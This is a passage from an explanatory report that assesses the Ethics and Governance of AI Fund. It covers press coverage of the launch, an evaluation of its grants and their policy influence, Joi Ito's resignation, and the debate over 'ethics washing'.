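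Writers who wanted different material mostly took it from the founders' other publicity. Silicon UK and TechRadar quoted Ibargüen from Knight's post about the Fund, and bit-tech assembled its article from MIT's announcement. The robotics site Robohub reprinted the MIT News text. Fortune and Fox News ran articles from other sites, so the two dozen outlets produced far fewer than two dozen original reports.

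Some details that outlets added to the press release were also careless. SiliconANGLE placed the AI Now symposium in New York on 7 July, but the release listed it at the Media Lab on 10 July. MediaPost described the Knight Foundation as led by Omidyar. TechRadar credited Hoffman with half of the money, but his share was half only of the $20 million that he and Omidyar Network had pledged together.

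Constellation Research's *MIT, Harvard, Tech Industry Luminaries Team Up on Fund for Ethical AI* (2017) seems to contain the only fresh comment on the Fund from a named person, the firm's own analyst Steve Wilson. He argued that some ethical problems will never be completely solved. Courts keep meeting cases that nobody foresaw and setting new precedents, while programmers have to plan for an algorithm's inputs in advance. This describes conventional software better than machine learning. Wilson accepted that machine learning might eventually handle surprises, but he expected there would always be "meta surprises" beyond it. If he was right, designing values into a product could not be enough, and somebody would have to remain responsible for the cases the designers had missed.

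Reporters had enough information to question how the founders would run the Fund. SiliconANGLE, Johnson and MediaPost all reported that the anchor institutions would sit on the governing board, but none mentioned the conflict of interest this created, or Ito's seat on Knight's board. Futurism and Constellation Research both quoted the Knight Foundation's question-and-answer page, but neither told potential applicants that the foundation had ruled out an open call there for the time being. There were no grants to examine yet, and short news items about charitable gifts rarely involve investigation. Even so, reporters would have had a better story than Skynet if they had asked how the board would handle the anchors' own grants.

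The writers who commented on the choice of institutions approved of it. Inside Philanthropy called both centres "highly respected", and Constellation Research described them as among the most "credible, independent and influential" research organisations in the world. Constellation Research also disclosed that Wilson had recently spoken at a conference organised by Digital Asia Hub, a Berkman Klein offshoot that received one of the Fund's first grants six months later.

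## Did the Fund do what its founders announced?

The Fund paid for a lot of research, as its founders had promised, and a few of its grants helped change laws or products. It did less to involve people outside American universities, and its two anchor institutions never became close partners. Most of the evidence comes from the 2022 evaluation, which relied heavily on the grantees' own accounts.

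### How the evaluators worked

The Miami Foundation hired Caribou Digital in August 2021, when the programme was almost over. Etulain and colleagues read more than 200 documents, including the grantees' proposals and progress reports. They also held 30 interviews, 25 of them with grantees, 3 with the anchor institutions and only 2 with outside organisations. Only 8 of the 37 grantees who received a survey returned it.

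Nearly everyone who described the Fund's effects had received its money. The evaluators acknowledge that most of their examples of influence on policy discussions were "offered or inferred, rather than explicitly measured", and conclude that the true effect may be larger than reported. It could just as well be smaller, because grantees have little reason to play down their influence and the evaluators, with only two outside interviews, could rarely check a claim with the officials or companies concerned.

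They also had no standard for judging the results, because the founders had set no targets and written no theory of change. They could count what the grantees did, but they left each donor to decide whether it was enough. They also couldn't tell what the same people would have done without the Fund, which matters most for Harvard and MIT because both had many other sources of money.

### Research and tools

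Etulain and colleagues found more than 250 publications, but these range from a paper in *Nature* to fact sheets from a campaign. The list also includes an *Atlantic* article by Jack Balkin and Jonathan Zittrain from October 2016, three months before the launch, so the Fund almost certainly did not pay for it.

In a random sample of 45 academic works, citations ranged from 0 to 985 per work. A third had at least 100, and 31% had five or fewer. That is a respectable result for academic research, though citations only show that other researchers noticed the work. Gordon Pennycook of the University of Regina, which received $275,000, said that his team's dozen or so papers on misinformation had well over 2,000 citations. He attributed this partly to timing, since the papers appeared just as many other researchers were turning to the subject.

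The Fund also supported people who disagreed with each other. The funded work included the Media Lab's Moral Machine, the website about driverless cars, but the evaluators' list also includes "Why Everyone Has It Wrong About the Ethics of Autonomous Vehicles", an article by John Basl and Jeff Behrends. According to the legal scholar Elettra Bietti in *Technology Ethics in Action* (2021), a special journal issue, Basl and Behrends argued that dilemmas like Moral Machine's are a poor guide to policy because they leave out how engineers develop machine learning.

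One grant went beyond the founders' focus on present harms. GovAI, which studies the governance of advanced AI, received $250,000, about 1% of the money. It published research on what AI experts believed and predicted about ethics and governance. The Fund also paid GovAI for a survey of public opinion, which had not appeared by the time of the evaluation.

The evidence on software is weaker. The evaluators list 21 tools that grantees built or improved, but found little sign of use for most of them. MuckRock, which helps journalists obtain and sort public records, reported 4,000 newsrooms and 70,000 registered users, but those figures cover its whole platform, and the $150,000 grant was for a single tool, Sidekick. The university courses that the anchors developed also seem to have ended.

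### Influence on decisions

According to Etulain and colleagues, 14 of the 39 grantees gave examples of informing governments or companies, and 10 linked their work to specific changes. Seven grantees, which had received $1.4 million between them, reported nothing beyond outputs such as papers and prototypes.

"Informing" is an easy standard to meet. One of the examples is a 2018 dinner where people from the anchor institutions gave Mark Zuckerberg their views on content moderation before he testified to Congress. The specific changes are better evidence, but the grantees' role in them varies a lot.

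| Change | Grantee and award | Evidence of a link |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon added tests for bias to a machine-learning product | Oxford Internet Institute, $365,000 | Amazon publicly credited the institute's research |
| Massachusetts towns and cities banned face surveillance | ACLU of Massachusetts, $500,000 | The grantee campaigned for the bans and hired a policy counsel with the grant |
| New York required its police to publish rules for each surveillance tool | Electronic Frontier Foundation, $235,000 | The grantee was part of a campaign that lasted several years |
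| 42 countries adopted the OECD's principles for AI | Berkman Klein Center, $8.3 million for all its work | The center says it advised the expert group |
| Twitter and Pinterest banned political advertising | Mozilla Foundation, $250,000 | Mozilla says its fellows contributed, but that direct attribution is difficult |

The Amazon case is the most convincing because the company confirmed it. Mozilla's is the least convincing because the platforms were under pressure from many sides.

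Some of the results directly address the founders' original concerns. Hoffman had complained in 2017 that the code behind AI decisions could be invisible. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, later joined the ACLU of Pennsylvania in a brief supporting defendants' right to challenge DNA-analysis software that implicated them in a crime. The court ruled that the software company's interest in secrecy could not outweigh a defendant's rights, and ordered the company to show the defence its code. In Massachusetts, the anchors helped write a letter asking legislators to look more carefully at risk scores for defendants awaiting trial, and the legislators changed their bill accordingly.

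Almost all the changes in government took place in North America, many of them in a single city or state. They were useful, but they fell far short of the Initiative's later mission.

### Who joined the table

The founders had promised to "expand the table", but Etulain and colleagues count only six grantees outside the United States, two each in South America, the United Kingdom and Asia. They must have counted Access Now as American, although its grant was for work in Brussels. Based on the amounts in the evaluation, the six received about 5% of the money. The four in South America and Asia received $555,000 in total, or 2.4%.

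These sums paid for some solid work. Chequeado, a fact-checking organisation in Argentina, used $75,000 to produce eight investigations of AI in areas such as disability, justice and health. The symposium on inclusion that ITS Rio held with the Berkman Klein Center drew more than 170 participants from over 40 countries, but it lasted only three days. The evaluators concluded that the Initiative could have done more, given its international ambitions.

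Universities received 80% of the money. The founders' list had included faith leaders, but the evaluators' descriptions of the projects do not mention them. Journalists were not on the list, yet The Markup, a news organisation that investigates how powerful institutions use technology, received $750,000 to get started and had raised $25 million by the end of its grant.

More than half of the projects treated the public as one of their audiences. CivilServant, a research project on online communities that received $275,000, also asked members of those communities to help choose its research questions.

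### Joining the disciplines

The Fund's clearest success at bringing disciplines together was helping to turn FAT ML, a small annual workshop held alongside the main machine-learning conferences, into an independent conference. The workshop's organisers did this with a $166,714 grant, less than 1% of the money the Fund awarded. The conference, now called ACM FAccT, is affiliated with the Association for Computing Machinery, a professional society for computer scientists.

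Solon Barocas, one of the organisers, told Etulain and colleagues that people often met at the conference and wrote a paper together for the next one, usually across disciplines. The organisers had also planned to keep an annotated bibliography of the field, but within a year there was too much to include. The Fund was not solely responsible for this growth, because Google, Facebook and Microsoft also sponsored the conference.

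The anchors had much more money but were much less successful at working together. They ran the Assembly programme and taught a joint course, and Ito and Zittrain wrote a paper on risk scores with Media Lab researchers. But the evaluators found that the Initiative's "structure and incentives" did not lead to sustained collaboration between the two institutions. Nobody made an official effort to bring the grantees together, either. Part of the reason the anchors did not collaborate more may be that they received separate grants, so neither depended on the other for funding. This is disappointing because the case for choosing them was largely that each had what the other lacked.

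### Ito's resignation and the charge of ethics washing

In August 2019, Ito apologised for his financial ties to Jeffrey Epstein. Ito had accepted money from Epstein for the Media Lab and for his own venture funds after Epstein pleaded guilty to a child prostitution charge in Florida, and had taken steps to keep Epstein's name out of official records. He resigned from his posts at MIT and Harvard and from several boards, including Knight's.

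None of the Fund's published accounts lists Epstein as a donor. But the Berkman Klein Center received a third annual grant in 2019 and the Media Lab did not. The evaluators don't explain the difference, though the Epstein scandal is a plausible reason.

Rodrigo Ochigame, a graduate student who had worked on AI ethics in Ito's group for 14 months, left immediately after the apology. That December, Ochigame attacked the whole field in *The Invention of “Ethical AI”* (2019), a long article in The Intercept. Ochigame argued that technology companies promoted "ethical AI" to avoid legal restrictions, and that universities made the strategy respectable. This is the charge of ethics washing, which Green (2021) defines in *The Contestation of Tech Ethics* as using the language of ethics to reduce public scrutiny and avoid regulation that would require real concessions.

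The argument depends on how strictly a government regulates a technology. The government can leave it to voluntary principles, require technical adjustments that hardly affect profits, or restrict and even ban its use. Ochigame says companies accept voluntary principles and mild rules but oppose bans. For instance, Microsoft lobbied in Washington state for a law requiring bias tests for facial recognition, while four cities elsewhere banned the technology. Research on making such a system fairer can then help the companies, because it suggests that the system would be acceptable once corrected.

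Ochigame's best evidence concerns the Partnership on AI, an industry coalition that the Media Lab had joined. In late 2018 the Partnership was drafting a statement on a California bill that would abolish cash bail and expand the use of risk scores. Ochigame and three colleagues had concluded that courts should not use the scores at all. They objected that the draft treated bias as a technical problem, and urged Ito to withdraw the lab from the Partnership. Ito privately agreed that the draft weakened the lab's objections, but the lab stayed. The final statement acknowledged that many experts thought nobody should be detained on a score alone, without an individual hearing.

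Ochigame connects the Fund to this strategy because its first director came from Google, it sponsored the FAT conference alongside large companies, and those companies often cited research that the Fund had helped pay for.

Ochigame's account is first-hand and quotes emails as support. Ito did not respond to a request for comment. Ochigame was not neutral about bail, having volunteered for Critical Resistance, a prison abolition group that opposed the scores. The article disclosed that Omidyar, one of the Fund's two largest donors, also funds The Intercept. If that had any influence, it presumably softened the criticism of the Fund.

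Still, the evidence is much stronger against the Partnership, which companies paid for, than against the Fund. Ochigame had told Ito that tens of millions of dollars from foundations and individuals should be enough for the lab to take a bold position. Ito's decision to stay shows that independent money did not guarantee independent conduct, but not that the grants served the companies. The Fund's publications include a 2019 statement in which Media Lab researchers and others warned of serious technical flaws in pretrial risk scores. Access Now, one of the first grantees, left the Partnership in 2020 because it had not found that the Partnership changed its member companies' attitudes.

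### A grant for legal bans

The strongest evidence against the charge is the $500,000 that the Fund gave to the ACLU of Massachusetts, its fourth-largest award outside the anchor institutions. In its "Press Pause on Face Surveillance" campaign, the civil liberties group sued for public records, organised a week of action with students and testified for a state moratorium on government use of the technology.

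Etulain and colleagues credit the campaign with contributing to eight local bans, although the ACLU itself counted seven in the survey response they quote. The state legislature also commissioned a study of whether tighter rules were needed. In October 2021 the Boston City Council voted unanimously to bring surveillance technology under its oversight.

According to Ochigame, "ethical AI" was supposed to prevent laws like these bans. Ochigame praises four cities for banning facial recognition, and one of them, Somerville, is in Massachusetts. The Intercept did not mention the ACLU grant. A fund meant to protect companies from legal limits would not have paid for this campaign.

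The ACLU grant was only about 2% of the Fund's awards, and the four advocacy organisations the Fund supported received about 5% between them. The grant does not refute Ochigame, who conceded that some research on AI ethics was "useful and nuanced" and claimed only that most of the well-funded work favoured adjustments over legal restrictions. The Fund was willing to support bans, but it spent far more on university research that companies could accept.

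### Replies to the charge

The article divided people who worked on the social effects of technology. Green reports that some thought Ochigame had oversimplified the story and ignored the scholars and activists who used ethics to expose harm. Safiya Noble, who has written on racism in search engines, called the article "All the way correct". Ruha Benjamin, another well-known critic of the industry, pointed out that many people doing such work did not call it "ethical AI". Much of this disagreement is about words. Ochigame's description fits the principles companies publish quite well, but not the ACLU's campaign.

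Bietti (2020) defended moral philosophy while accepting much of the criticism of companies. *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing* uses "ethics bashing" for the habit of dismissing ethics as a mere cover for bad behaviour. Its first draft is dated 1 December 2019, almost three weeks before Ochigame's article, so it was not a reply. A longer version in *Technology Ethics in Action* cites Ochigame. There Bietti argues that law and ethics are not rivals, because people who make and interpret laws have to make moral judgements. Anyone who demands a ban on facial recognition because it harms people is making a moral argument.

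Bietti objects that ethics work inside companies cannot go beyond what the employer allows. An in-house philosopher may be free to ask whether a facial recognition system works equally well on black and white faces, but not whether the police should have it at all. This is also a useful test for the Fund. The ACLU of Massachusetts clearly passed it. The Media Lab did less well, since its researchers were free to say courts should not use risk scores but could not get the lab to act on that view.

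Bietti had some connection to the Fund. The longer version of Bietti's article thanks Zittrain and Urs Gasser, two of the Fund's principals. The special issue came out of a working group at the Berkman Klein Center, yet Green's article in the same issue calls technology ethics in practice "vague and toothless" and repeats Ochigame's accusations at length. The center thus gave critics of the field a place to meet. Phan, Goldenfein and colleagues later reprinted Ochigame's article in *Economies of Virtue*.

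### Larger pools of money

Only one of the Fund's five original donors, Omidyar Network, helped found Humanity AI, a coalition of ten foundations that in October 2025 pledged $500 million over five years. The MacArthur Foundation's announcement does not give Omidyar Network's share. The total is almost twenty times what the Fund's donors pledged, but the comparison is a little unfair because, as Fast Company Middle East's *Big Philanthropy teams up to take on Big AI* explains, the members also make grants on their own. In May 2026, Omidyar Network's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* (2026) announced the first grants from the common pool, including $500,000 each for AI Now and the Partnership on AI. The coalition set aside $10 million of the $18 million for an open call, whereas the Fund had awarded 3% of its money that way.
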